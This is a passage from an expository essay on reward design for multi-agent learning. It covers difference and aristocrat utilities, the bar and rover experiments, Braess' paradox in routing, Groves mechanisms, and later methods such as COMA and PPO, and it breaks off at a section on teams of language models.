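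Boltzmann choice is sensitive to the scale of rewards, so using the same temperatures for all three utilities could have distorted the comparison. This is less of a concern between the two aligned utilities, team utility and the difference utility, because Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between an agent's estimates. The two utilities differ by a term that the agent's own action can't change, and that term cancels once the estimates for all seven nights include it. If the other agents' actions were fixed, both kinds of learner would end up with the same choice probabilities at the same temperature. The delay therefore comes from variation in the other agents' actions and from the time the estimates take to include a large common term.

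Equal division is harder to compare on these terms. In the best week, an agent on the packed night gains by moving under equal division, and that gain is more than ten times as large as the loss from moving under the aligned utilities. At the same temperature, agents therefore behave less randomly under equal division. A higher temperature would have slowed their drift away from the good arrangement but could not have reversed it, because agents gain by moving at any temperature.

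### Which action to put in its place

Every fixed replacement gives an aligned utility, but some give a more learnable one. Wolpert and Tumer considered staying at home, attending all seven nights, and attending an average week as replacements. In an average week, the agent spends one seventh of itself on each night. No agent can do this, but the utility can still be calculated because the formula for a night's value accepts fractions of an agent. If the replacement is attending every night, an agent in the crowd in the best week gets 0.16 for staying there and 0.14 for joining a night of six. The loss from moving is again 0.027.

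The *aristocrat utility* subtracts an average over everything the agent might have done:

AU_i(z) = G(z) − Σ_a p_i(a) · G(z with agent i's action replaced by a)

Here p_i(a) is the probability that agent i takes action a. The reward measures how much better the agent's action was than its usual mix of actions, given what everyone else did. An agent that takes a typical action gets a reward near zero. According to Tumer and Agogino, this choice maximises learnability among all difference utilities, under approximations they describe as usually benign.

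The aristocrat utility has a circularity problem. Its formula requires the agent's current choice probabilities, but giving the agent a new utility changes its behaviour and therefore those probabilities, so the utility no longer matches the agent it was computed for. One solution is to fix the probabilities in advance, for instance by treating all actions as equally likely. Another is to use an ordinary difference utility that replaces the agent's action with the average action, which approximates the aristocrat utility without requiring any probabilities.

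Wolpert and Tumer compared replacement actions in their 2001 bar experiments, with 60 agents and 100 runs. Tumer and Agogino later summarised the earlier results as showing that a replacement close to the agent's expected action almost always produced a higher G than the null action. The closer the replacement is to what the agent normally does, the more of the other agents' influence appears in both terms and cancels. For an agent that attends one night a week, staying at home is much closer to its usual behaviour than attending all seven nights, while for an agent that attends six, attending all seven is closer.

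Tumer and Agogino tested the same choice on a harder task, in which simulated rovers collect tokens of different values on a grid. A token disappears once a rover picks it up, and G is the total value collected in an episode. The rovers had to learn sequences of moves, because the way to valuable squares could lead through poor ones. In one layout, with 40 rovers, the most valuable tokens lay in one corner. Rovers rewarded with the value of their own tokens all headed for that corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers using the team utility did slightly better and learned slowly. Those using the null action or the aristocrat utility did very well, and those using the average action came close to the best possible result. With 100 rovers on a larger grid, the average action was clearly better than the null action.

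The failure of the selfish rovers depended on how the tokens were laid out. The selfish utility did better when moderately valuable tokens surrounded the best ones, because even rovers that all went the same way collected a good deal of value. A misaligned utility does the most harm when agents that pursue it get in one another's way.

### When other agents react

The proof that difference utilities are aligned requires that the subtracted term not depend on the agent's action. That holds exactly for a single week in the bar, where all agents choose at once. Over many weeks, an agent's choice also affects what the others learn and later do. To keep the proof valid, one would have to replace everything the action influences, including the other agents' later behaviour. Wolpert and colleagues replaced only the agent's own picks and argued that its influence on the others was small enough to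 neglect. The near-optimal results support this argument for the bar.

They also built a case where this shortcut fails. Some agents were leaders, and each leader had two followers that always went on the same night as the leader. The shortcut removes only the leader from the calculation and leaves the followers in, although they would never have gone without it. Suppose there are two nights, and G is 10 if all three go on Friday and 6 if they all go on Saturday. Suppose also that the formula for G would give 9 if the followers went alone on Friday and 0 if they went alone on Saturday. The leader's reward is then 10 − 9 = 1 for Friday and 6 − 0 = 6 for Saturday, so it chooses Saturday, and G is 4 lower than if it had chosen Friday.

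With payoffs chosen to cause this problem, world reward in the experiment started low and fell further. The system then looked for agents whose choices were correlated, put them into groups of three, and removed whole groups instead of single agents when computing the difference utility. After this regrouping at week 500, performance jumped to the best possible level. In the example, removing all three agents gives a difference utility of 10 for Friday and 6 for Saturday (if an empty night is worth nothing), so the leader picks correctly. The difference utility therefore requires some knowledge of who influences whom, though a system may be able to estimate this from past behaviour.

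### Routing and Braess' paradox

A data network is a more realistic test. Each router chooses where to send its packets next, and each packet slows down others that use the same equipment. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) compared shortest-path routing, in which each router minimises the delay to its own packets, with routers that learned under a difference utility.

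Braess' paradox shows how shortest-path routing can go wrong. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one stretch with a travel time of 10x when x drivers use it and another with a travel time of 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, every driver's travel time is 30 + 53 = 83. A new road then opens that links the two 10x stretches and has a travel time of 10 + x. It would cut the travel time of a driver alone on the network from 61 to 31. But with six drivers, the equilibrium has two on each of the three paths. Four drivers then use each 10x stretch, and every driver's travel time rises to 92, so the new road has made all six worse off even though each chose the best path available.

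In simulations of a network with this shape, adding the link at a load of four raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learning routers. Wolpert and Tumer tested networks of five to eighteen routers. In the most extreme comparison, the cost per packet was 32 per cent higher under shortest-path routing than with the learning routers. The learning routers almost always avoided the paradox, though new links raised their costs slightly in a handful of cases.

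Wolpert and Tumer stress that their routers managed this with cruder information than the shortest-path routers, which had direct access to all the loads. But the routers' learning method was very basic. Each router looked up the most similar past situation and assumed that the result would be the same. To imitate a better learner, they let a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of all loads make some of the routing decisions. Without that help, the basic learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network described above, and worse on a larger one. The results are therefore good evidence that the difference utility is a better goal for a router than its own packets' cost, but weaker evidence that a very simple learner can achieve that goal unaided.

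### What the calculation requires

The utilities differ in how much information is needed to compute each agent's reward. Equal division in the bar and the difference utility with the null action require only the attendance on the agent's own night. Team utility requires the attendance on all seven nights, which a central source has to send to every agent. The aristocrat utility and the other replacements considered above also require this, because they compare the agent's night with nights it did not attend. The null action may therefore be the better choice where communication is difficult, even if agents learn more slowly with it.

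In the routing problem, each router can compute its contribution to the difference utility from the traffic it handles, and the network can pass these numbers along much as it already passes routing tables. Team utility would require telling every router the throughput of the entire network at every step, which Wolpert and Tumer considered usually infeasible.

A drawback of the difference utility is that someone must be able to work out what G would have been if the agent had acted differently. In the bar problem, this takes one line of arithmetic because the designer wrote the formula for G. A company that knows only its total profit for the year can pay every employee a share of it, as Tumer and Agogino suggest with their example of stock options. To pay each employee according to the difference utility, it would have to estimate what the profit would have been without that person. The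 learner does not need any of this knowledge, since it receives only the resulting number.

### Tolls and Groves mechanisms

Economists derived closely related formulas while studying how to get people to act for the common good. One solution is to charge people for the harm they do to others. An agent that joins six others for a night gets an equal share of 0.311 and lowers the others' combined share by 0.339. A toll of 0.339 would leave it with −0.027 (after rounding), which is exactly its difference utility. Tumer and Agogino acknowledge this resemblance to Vickrey tolls, which charge road users for the congestion they cause.

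They also compare their approach with Groves mechanisms, which apply the same principle to information. In a Groves mechanism, all participants report how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Payments then leave each participant with that total, minus a term that doesn't depend on their own report. This has the form of a difference utility, with a report in place of an action. Participants can't gain by exaggerating, for the same reason that an agent with a difference utility can't gain by lowering G. The best-known Groves mechanism, the Clarke mechanism, subtracts the highest total that the others could have reached without the participant. The difference utility with the null action instead keeps the others' actions fixed, which makes it much easier to compute.

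Tumer and Agogino regard their utility as a generalisation of Groves' mechanism, because it applies to any world utility over any length of time and allows replacements other than absence. Groves mechanisms already allow a free choice of the subtracted term, however, and economists use that freedom for a different purpose. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) looks for versions that take as little money as possible from the participants, whereas the NASA group chooses the term to make rewards less noisy. Tumer and Agogino also describe Groves' mechanism too narrowly, as restricted to resources like a lighthouse, which one agent can use without leaving less for others. Apt and colleagues give the allocation of resources as an example of what such mechanisms do.

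Payments are a serious problem when the participants are people. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) explains that they generally don't balance, so money may have to flow into or out of the system. The imbalance can be large. In the bar's best week, each of the 36 agents on the good nights has an equal share of 0.368 and a difference utility of 0.034, so its toll is 0.334. The tolls add up to 12.0 out of a total value of 13.2. If that money left the group, the agents would keep only 1.2, less than the 3.1 they would have had in the even spread without tolls. A town that ran its bar this way would have to return the money without undoing the incentives. With artificial agents, the private utility is only a number that the learning rule uses, so nobody pays anything and the group keeps the whole 13.2.

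## The argument for simple agents, premise by premise

In their 2001 paper, Wolpert and Tumer used simple learning algorithms to concentrate on the effects of the utilities rather than on the algorithms that use them. They expected even slightly better algorithms to give better results. Their footnote about the "patently deficient" learners in the bar literature adds a lower limit on learner quality, below which nobody could interpret the results. Tumer and Agogino later made the same assumption, that the learners are "individually fairly good at what they do".

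This reasoning depends on four premises, which neither paper states separately. First, when the learner is held fixed, differences in outcome come from the utilities. Second, what makes a utility good does not depend on the learner. Third, better learners would only improve the results. Fourth, the learner, though simple, is good enough for its results to be informative.

### One learner for every utility

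An experimenter who changes only the private utility can attribute any change in the outcome to it, at least for the learner being tested. But every learner has settings, and a setting can suit one utility better than another. The shared settings that Wolpert and colleagues used in 1999 may have favoured one utility.

Temperature alone can decide whether such a comparison finds any difference. Suppose the 168 agents are spread evenly across the nights and one night happens to gain an extra agent. Under an aligned utility, the average reward for going on that night rises by about 0.0056, because one more agent does less harm in a larger crowd. Boltzmann choice at temperature T then draws roughly 24 × 0.0056 / T more agents to that night. The crowd keeps growing if this number is greater than one, and the imbalance dies out if it is smaller.

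The results change at a temperature of about 0.13. Above it, agents with the team utility or the difference utility stay as evenly spread as agents under equal division, and the week is worth about 3.5 in all three cases. At a temperature of 0.02, agents with an aligned utility can settle with about eight on each of six nights and the rest on the seventh, which makes the week worth about 12. Equal division still produces an even spread. So an experimenter using the same payoffs and learning rule could find a large advantage for the aligned utilities or none, depending on the temperature.

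In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer varied the temperature and, in one set of experiments, tuned it for each utility, so the winner there did not win because a shared setting happened to favour it. But after tuning, a utility that works only in a narrow range of temperatures can look as good as one that works at almost any temperature, and a designer who cannot tune the agents in advance would want to know how wide the range is. Results across a range of temperatures are therefore more useful than results at a single shared setting or at the best setting for each utility.

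### What depends on the learner

If the qualities of a good utility did not depend on the learner, a ranking of utilities found with bar learners would hold for any agent. Wolpert and Tumer's central equation, which splits the chance of a high world utility into three factors, makes it possible to check this.

| Factor | What it describes | Does it depend on the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| P(ε_g \| s) | How close the agents come to their best actions by their own utilities | Yes |
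| P(ε_G \| ε_g, s) | Whether those actions are also the best ones for G | No, if the utilities are aligned |
| P(G \| ε_G, s) | How high G is when no agent, or hardly any, could raise it alone | Yes, through the equilibrium that the group reaches |

Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert note in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* that the details of the learning algorithms enter the equation through the probabilities of the agents' joint actions, which underlie all of it. Alignment fixes the middle factor whatever those probabilities are.

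Even this guarantee can fail when a learner averages its rewards. Alignment is defined over pairs of joint actions that differ only in what one agent does, but a bar learner compares averages over whatever the other agents happened to do. Suppose that action A always gives G = 2, while action B gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, depending on another agent's choice. Let the private utility be G², which is aligned because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. The agent's average reward is 4 for A and 4.5 for B, so it learns to choose B, and the average G falls from 2 to 1.5. An agent that saw the other's choice before acting would choose B when it gives 3 and A otherwise, and G would average 2.5. Difference utilities avoid the problem because they change by exactly the same amount as G when the agent changes its action, so their averages do too.

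How well agents do by their own utilities depends on how well they learn and on how noisy their rewards are, which the learner also affects. Wolpert and Tumer measured this noise by what they called *opacity*, roughly the inverse of learnability. It is the change in an agent's private utility when the other agents switch actions, divided by the change when the agent itself switches. They proved that opacity limits how high an agent's expected score can be. Low opacity is therefore necessary for a high score but does not guarantee one, although they report that the limit is usually tight in practice.

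This calculation weights the alternative actions by how likely the agents are to take them, so the same utility can have a different opacity for different learners. In the bar, the team reward fluctuates a good deal while everyone is exploring, but hardly at all once most agents keep to one night. The difference utility's advantage in noise is greatest early on, and it lasts longer for agents that explore for longer.

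The aristocrat utility makes the dependence explicit, because its formula contains the agent's own choice probabilities. Tumer and colleagues could not compute it exactly in the rover task, because a rover with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4^10 possible sequences, or about a million. Instead, they averaged over the four moves available at the latest step and treated them as equally likely. This version gave good results but did no better than the simpler difference utility, which ranks below the aristocrat utility in theory.

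The learner can also determine which equilibrium a group reaches. In the radio-channel example, G is 2 if both agents choose channel A and 1 if both choose channel B. If an agent's partner chooses B with probability x, then B is worth x on average and A is worth 2(1 − x), so B is better only if x is above two thirds. At a temperature of 0.1, two agents that start on B stay there. With these payoffs, the Boltzmann formula has no such resting point at temperatures above about 0.32. The agents then meet on A by chance often enough to learn that it is worth more, and at a temperature of 0.4 each ends up choosing A more than 99 per cent of the time.

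The utility is identical in the two cases. Simulated annealing uses the same effect, with a temperature that starts high and gradually falls. Tumer and colleagues report that a hybrid of annealing and their utilities outperformed annealing alone by more than two orders of magnitude.

So the more a ranking of utilities found with simple learners depends on alignment, the more safely it carries over to other learners. Claims about how quickly agents learn under a utility, or which of several equilibria they reach, need to be retested with each new kind of learner.

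### When better learning makes things worse

Wolpert and Tumer expected better algorithms to perform better, which is reasonable if the agents' utilities are aligned. If the utilities are misaligned, an agent that gets better at pursuing its own goal can do more damage.

The version of the bar in which only one night counts is an example. If the agents choose nights at random, about 24 of them come on the valuable night, and the week is worth about 3.5 on average. Under equal division, agents that learn at a temperature of 0.1 end up with about 33 on that night, and the week is worth about 1.2. Agents that always took the action with the highest reward would all come that night, and the week would be worth almost nothing. Better learning thus reduces the world utility, G, at every stage. An experimenter who tuned the temperature to maximise G would choose one so high that the agents ignored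 their rewards.

Tumer and colleagues describe an even smaller case. Two rovers stand in a row of six squares, rover 1 on the first square and rover 2 on the fourth. A token worth 10 lies on the third square and one worth 5 on the sixth. Each rover moves twice. Rover 1 can reach only the larger token, on its second move. Rover 2 can take the larger token on its first move or the smaller one on its second.

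If each rover's utility is the value of its own tokens, rover 2 takes the 10, rover 1 gets nothing and G is 10. G would be 15 if rover 2 went right instead, because the rovers would collect both tokens. If rover 1 always goes right and rover 2 moves at random, rover 2 picks up the smaller token a quarter of the time and G averages 11.25. The group therefore does better when rover 2 learns nothing than when it is a perfect selfish learner.

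Results can also get worse for a time when the utility is aligned. In an experiment with ten rovers on a ten-by-ten grid, Tumer and colleagues found that performance fell early on for both selfish rovers and rovers with the team utility, as they learned the wrong actions. Only the rovers with the team utility recovered. If the experiment had ended during this decline, learning would have looked harmful under both utilities.

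Choosing more precisely isn't always an advantage either. The two agents on channel B get stuck at a temperature of 0.1 because they so rarely try anything else, and an agent that always picked the action with the highest estimate would be stuck even more firmly. In Wolpert and colleagues' leader-and-follower case, a better learner would only have found the wrong night sooner.

### How good is good enough?

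The two-rover example also shows how poor a learner can be before an aligned utility stops working. Under the difference utility, rover 2 gets a reward after each move. If it takes the larger token, it gets 10 for the first move, then −10 for the second because rover 1 would have picked up that token then if rover 2 had not been there. The total is 0, against 5 for going right twice, so the utility correctly favours going right.

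A learner has to connect the penalty with the earlier move that caused it. A Q-learner does this through γ, the weight it gives to future rewards. It values going left at 10 − 10γ and going right at 5γ, so it goes right only if γ is above two thirds. The bar learner doesn't look ahead, which amounts to γ = 0. It would take the larger token just as a selfish rover does, and an experimenter who looked only at the outcome might wrongly conclude that the difference utility is no better than the selfish one.

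Tumer and colleagues used a Q-learner that does look ahead, but their comparison was still sensitive to another setting. 't Hoen and Bohte (2003) repeated the experiment in *COllective INtelligence with Sequences of Actions*. The rovers start in the middle of a ten-by-ten grid. Tokens fill one corner and increase in value towards the edge, and two more valuable tokens lie near the start. The learners use a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and Boltzmann choice at a temperature equivalent to about 0.26.

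In the original experiment, the learning rate for each square fell with the number of visits to it:

α = 1 / (1 + 0.0002 × visits)

With this rule, 't Hoen and Bohte reproduced the poor result for selfish rovers, a world utility of about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. When they fixed α at 0.1 and changed nothing else, the selfish rovers reached about 0.8 within 300 episodes. The difference utility matched the original findings in a typical best case but did worse on average over 100 runs. 't Hoen and Bohte concluded that selfish rovers performed about as well on this task as rovers with the more elaborate utility.

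The formula may explain why the original rate did so badly. A square needs 20,000 visits before α falls to 0.2. If each rover makes ten moves in an episode, as in the original experiment, it makes only 3,000 moves in 300 episodes. Even if it spent them all on one square, α would still be above 0.6. Each estimate would then depend mostly on the latest reward, so a rover that had just lost a token to another would abandon a good route, even though it might have won the token the next time. 't Hoen and Bohte likewise attribute strong fluctuations in behaviour to the high early rate. With a smaller α, selfish rovers could gradually focus on collecting tokens despite competing, and the rich corner helped by attracting them to an area with many tokens.

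Tumer and colleagues attributed the selfish rovers' failure to competition for the most valuable tokens. The replication suggests a different cause for at least a large part of the gap. The rovers were probably also doing badly by their own utility, which is a failure in the learning factor rather than the alignment factor. Measuring each rover's score by its private utility would separate the two explanations, because a low score would point to the learner and a high score with a low G would point to the utility.

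### Harder grids and stronger learners

't Hoen and Bohte did not conclude that the choice of utility was unimportant. They designed two tasks that required rovers to coordinate more closely. They also allowed diagonal moves and randomised the order in which the rovers moved. In the first task, eight rovers make ten moves each on a grid filled with tokens of equal value, so they have to spread out from a shared starting area without crossing one another's paths. In the second, tokens of different values lie along the edge of an 11-by-11 grid, and each rover has five moves. The group can collect everything only if each rover goes for a different token, including the low-value ones.

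| Task | Selfish utility | Team utility | Difference utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Close to 0.8 | Similar | 0.82, or near the maximum with a penalty for revisits |
| Tokens on the edge | Just under 0.5, and only for a time | About 0.7, even after 50,000 episodes | All tokens, with a penalty for revisits |

On the edge task, selfish rovers all went for the most valuable tokens. As competition grew, the rewards for these tokens fell and the rovers became indecisive. Slower learning did not solve this, so the selfish utility better explains the poor result here.

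On the full grid, the difference utility at first had almost no advantage. 't Hoen and Bohte traced this to rovers looping. A rover lost the value of any token that another rover was picking up at the same moment, but it lost nothing by returning to a square it had already emptied. So the rovers learned a safe partial route and repeated it. To prevent this, they added a penalty for revisiting a square, and performance rose to near the maximum. 't Hoen and Bohte used the penalty in all their later experiments with the difference utility, because the results were much worse without it.

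With this penalty, the utility is no longer strictly a difference utility. Suppose a rover has to cross a square where it has already collected a token worth 1 to reach a new token worth 0.5. Going there raises G by 0.5, but the rover loses 1 and gains 0.5, so its own utility falls by 0.5. 't Hoen and Bohte's calculation of the basic reward also departs from the definition. When two rovers reach a token together, they collect it once, so removing either rover would leave G the same. A true difference utility would therefore give each of them 0 for the token, but their version gave each a loss. Their version also gave the full reward to a rover that grabbed a token just before another could reach it, which is more than a difference utility would give.

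The loops may therefore come partly from how they calculated the reward. Either way, they got the best results by adjusting the utility to the behaviour of a particular learner. The results on the harder grids are good evidence that rewards which discourage duplicated effort work better than selfish or team rewards, but weaker evidence for the exact difference utility.

't Hoen and Bohte also gave the rovers stronger learning methods, on a version of the edge task with the tokens moved one square inwards. Plain Q-learning passes a reward back slowly. If a rover finds a token on its fifth move, the first episode changes only the estimate for that move, and the next can change the estimate for the fourth. The token therefore takes at least five episodes to affect the estimate for the first move. Q(λ) keeps a record of the moves that led to a reward and updates all their estimates at once, with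 less weight on earlier moves. It sped up learning considerably, and the rovers reached the maximum.

Changing the reward helped almost as much as changing the learner. In one variant, a rover that took a token another rover was going to collect later lost the token's value immediately, so it didn't have to connect an early move with a later loss. Learning under this reward was nearly as fast as with Q(λ). A designer can sometimes make up for a weak learner by choosing a reward that is easier to learn from.

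The last method was a form of planning in which each rover practised against the other rovers' recorded moves two or three times per episode instead of once. The group reached good results in fewer episodes. These findings support Wolpert and Tumer's expectation that better learners do better, but only for rewards designed to keep the rovers from interfering with one another. 't Hoen and Bohte did not report the same upgrades for selfish rovers, so the experiments do not show whether stronger learning would widen or narrow the gap between the utilities.

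### Traders who bid at random

Economists had already tried a more radical simplification. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in market experiments with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The programs had no memory and did not learn. In one version, a budget constraint kept buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them.

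With this constraint, the markets achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, a measure called allocative efficiency. Suppose two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The largest possible gain is 8, when the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 2 and the others don't trade. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 8, the other two can still trade, for a total gain of 2 + 4 = 6. In this example, random trading that continues until no permitted trade is left therefore achieves at least 75 per cent of the possible gains. Without the constraint, the buyer at 6 might buy from the seller at 8, which would reduce the total gain by 2.

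Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. This is a stronger claim than Wolpert and Tumer's. Gode and Sunder tested directly whether the traders' ability matters by keeping the market's rules and replacing capable traders with random ones, rather than by varying the utility. But random traders would be useless for comparing utilities, because they would behave the same way whatever their goals were.

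The budget constraint stops traders from accepting a loss. An auctioneer normally couldn't enforce this, because they don't know what an item is worth to a buyer and can't prevent the buyer from overpaying. The constraint makes the traders act in their own interests at least to some extent, so part of what Gode and Sunder attribute to the market's structure could equally count as minimal intelligence in the traders.

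Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* challenged another apparent implication of Gode and Sunder's experiments, that market structure leads prices to their theoretical equilibrium whatever the traders' intelligence. In the example, any price between 6 and 8 is an equilibrium, because only one buyer and one seller would gain by trading at that price. If the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 trade at a price of 3, the total gain is still 8, but the price is far from equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten showed that the average prices of random traders can differ significantly from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the gap can be predicted from the probabilities of the random bids. A market can therefore achieve all possible gains and still set the wrong prices, which matters to the traders because the price determines how they split the gain.

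Nearly thirty years after the original experiments, Gode's co-author Sunder drew a similar distinction in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022). He writes that simulations with simple agents show that some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it. He sees this as a way to explain why some markets come close to the predictions of economic theory despite human traders' limited abilities, while others deviate systematically.

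In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman found equilibria among a small set of simple traders, then used reinforcement learning to search a much larger set of strategies for one that would do better. They found profitable deviations, so an equilibrium among simple agents may hold only because they have so few strategies to choose from. This is less of a problem in the seven-night bar, where even a sophisticated agent has only seven possible actions each week. If the others have settled at an equilibrium, a stronger learner could gain only by exploiting how they react from one week to the next.

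## The same payoffs with stronger reinforcement learners

Games that leave more room for skill than the seven-night bar are a harder test for findings about simple agents. An experimenter can keep such a game's payoffs and replace only the learning algorithm. Researchers have done roughly this with teams that share a goal and sellers that compete for customers.

### From the bar to the beach

In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) gave 100 full Q-learners a close relative of the bar problem. The agents start on a beach with five sections. Each agent observes its current section and moves left, moves right or stays. A section's value follows the bar's formula, with a comfortable crowd size of c = 7. The beach's total value is highest, about 10.3, when seven agents are on each of four sections and the other 72 are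 on the fifth. An even spread gives a total of about 5.7.

The agents received the value of their own section, the total for the whole beach, or the difference reward. Agents rewarded for their own section did poorly, those rewarded for the whole beach did significantly better, and those with the difference reward did significantly better still. The order is the same as in the 1999 bar experiment, although these learners had states and explored by occasionally taking a random action rather than by Boltzmann choice.

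Devlin and colleagues also gave some agents a hint, an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is the designer's rating of a state. This reward doesn't change the game's Nash equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. Agents with the difference reward converged 23.8 times faster when the hint directed each of them to a particular section. That hint contained most of the solution, so the speedup came more from the designer's knowledge than from the agents' ability to learn.

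### A difference utility for neural networks

Many deep reinforcement learners adjust their choice probabilities directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. In these *policy-gradient* methods, a neural network with parameters θ gives each action a a probability p(a). After an action that leads to a total reward of R, the agent changes θ in proportion to

R · ∇ ln p(a)

The gradient ∇ ln p(a) is the direction in which the action becomes more likely, so actions followed by high rewards gain probability. Subtracting a number b from R makes no difference on average, provided that b does not depend on the action:

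Σ_a p(a) · b · ∇ ln p(a) = b · ∇ Σ_a p(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

Researchers call b a *baseline*. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. In a single round, the term that a difference utility subtracts from G meets the same condition, so it is a baseline too.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built a method called COMA on this idea. It gives agent i the signal

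A_i(s, z) = Q(s, z) − Σ_a p_i(a) · Q(s, z with agent i's action replaced by a)

where Q(s, z) is the team's expected future reward if the agents take the joint action z in state s. This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G.

Suppose an agent takes action A with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.3, and A is always worth 2 more to the team. If its teammate does well, the team earns 10 with A and 8 with B. If the teammate does badly, the team earns 4 with A and 2 with B. An agent that receives the team reward may therefore get 8 for B in one round and 4 for A in the next. The counterfactual baseline is 9.4 in the good case and 3.4 in the bad one. Subtracting it from the team reward gives 0.6 for A and −1.4 for B in both cases.

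Foerster and colleagues point out that policy-gradient learners avoid the circularity of the aristocrat utility because the baseline does not change the average update, whatever the current choice probabilities are.

Estimating Q is a new difficulty, since the bar's designer had a formula for G. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft. They could not restart a battle from an arbitrary moment to see what another action would have led to, so they trained a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate Q from the full state of the battle and the actions of all agents. They needed the critic only for training. During a battle, each agent controlled one unit and saw only that unit's surroundings.

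Every agent received the same team reward, based on damage, kills and victory. The table compares COMA with two other methods by the average percentage of battles won at the end of training.

| Team | Local critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 |

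The ordinary baseline is the expected reward from the current state, whatever the agents do next. Replacing it with the counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for three of the four teams, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Going from local critics to a central one added 13 to 27 points, so most of COMA's lead over independent learners came from better information during training. With the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, COMA still won fewer battles than the 63 per cent won by a hand-written rule that moved units into range and attacked one enemy at a time.

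### When the counterfactual is wrong

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argued that Q is needlessly hard to learn, because it depends on the agents' future behaviour, which keeps changing as they learn. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the aristocrat utility to the immediate reward R at each step and adds up the results, with later steps counting for less:

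Σ_t γ^t [ R(s_t, z_t) − Σ_a p_i(a) · R(s_t, z_t with agent i's action replaced by a) ]

If the designer knows the reward function, this needs no critic. A second version learns the reward function from experience, which is an ordinary prediction problem.

Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks on a ten-by-ten grid. In one, the agents had to spread out over landmarks. With three agents, COMA and both versions of Dr.Reinforce learned well, but with larger teams, only the version of Dr.Reinforce that knew the reward function kept reaching high rewards. In the other task, the agents had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With five or eight agents, COMA did worse than independent learners that used the team reward, so an inaccurate counterfactual can be worse than none. However, the researchers tuned the learning rates for three agents and kept them for larger teams,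 which may have hurt some methods more than others.

They also claim to prove that Dr.Reinforce and the team reward move the agents in the same direction on average. The proof works for the current step but not for later ones, because an action affects which states come next, and the later baselines depend on those states. For example, suppose an agent first moves left or right, for no immediate reward. Every action at the second step then earns 10 if the agent moved right and 0 if it moved left. Moving right earns a higher team reward, but the difference reward at the second step is 0 either way (10 − 10 or 0 − 0), so the agent learns nothing about its first move.

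COMA does not have this problem, because Q includes future rewards. On the landmark task, the reward depends on how close the agents are to the landmarks, so a good move probably raises the reward quickly. The problem may therefore have done little harm there. The NASA group faced the same problem when an agent's choice influenced what others did later.

### PPO on team reward alone

Other researchers got good results by improving the learner without changing the reward. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change an agent's behaviour. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent PPO learners, each with only a local value estimate, could match or beat leading methods that learn a joint value for the whole team.

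Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested PPO more widely. They used two versions, IPPO with local critics and MAPPO with a central critic. In both, all agents share one reward, and neither version uses a counterfactual. The main comparison was with QMix, which learns a value for each agent and combines these into a value for the team. On a StarCraft map with 27 agents against 30 enemies, MAPPO won 94 per cent of battles, IPPO 70 per cent and QMix 39 per cent. In six football exercises, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts and QMix in 3 to 16 per cent.

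Yu and colleagues also used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO scored 24.00 using only local information, and MAPPO scored 23.89. Relying on local information became a handicap in larger groups, where the central critic gave MAPPO a lead of 0.5 points with three players, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five.

These results are consistent with the theory behind the difference utility, in which the main weakness of team reward is noise. PPO reduces the effect of noise by subtracting its critic's estimate of the reward from the current situation and by limiting how much each update changes the policy. In most of these experiments the agents also shared one network, so each learned from the experience of all. PPO was a strong enough learner to make up for the harder reward, which complements 't Hoen and Bohte's 2003 finding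 that an easier reward could make up for a weaker learner.

PPO's ordinary baseline does not remove the noise from teammates' simultaneous actions. The main comparisons do not show whether a counterfactual baseline would have improved PPO further, because the other algorithms differed from PPO in much more than how they assigned credit. For the same reason, COMA's overall ranking does not show how well counterfactual credit works. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which QMix clearly outperformed COMA, but the two differ in their learning algorithms as well as in how they divide a reward among teammates.

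### Teams of language models

The same problem arises in training language models that work in teams. Several models write messages or candidate answers, and only the final answer earns a reward. Each action is a whole message, so COMA's method of adding up the values of all possible actions cannot be used.

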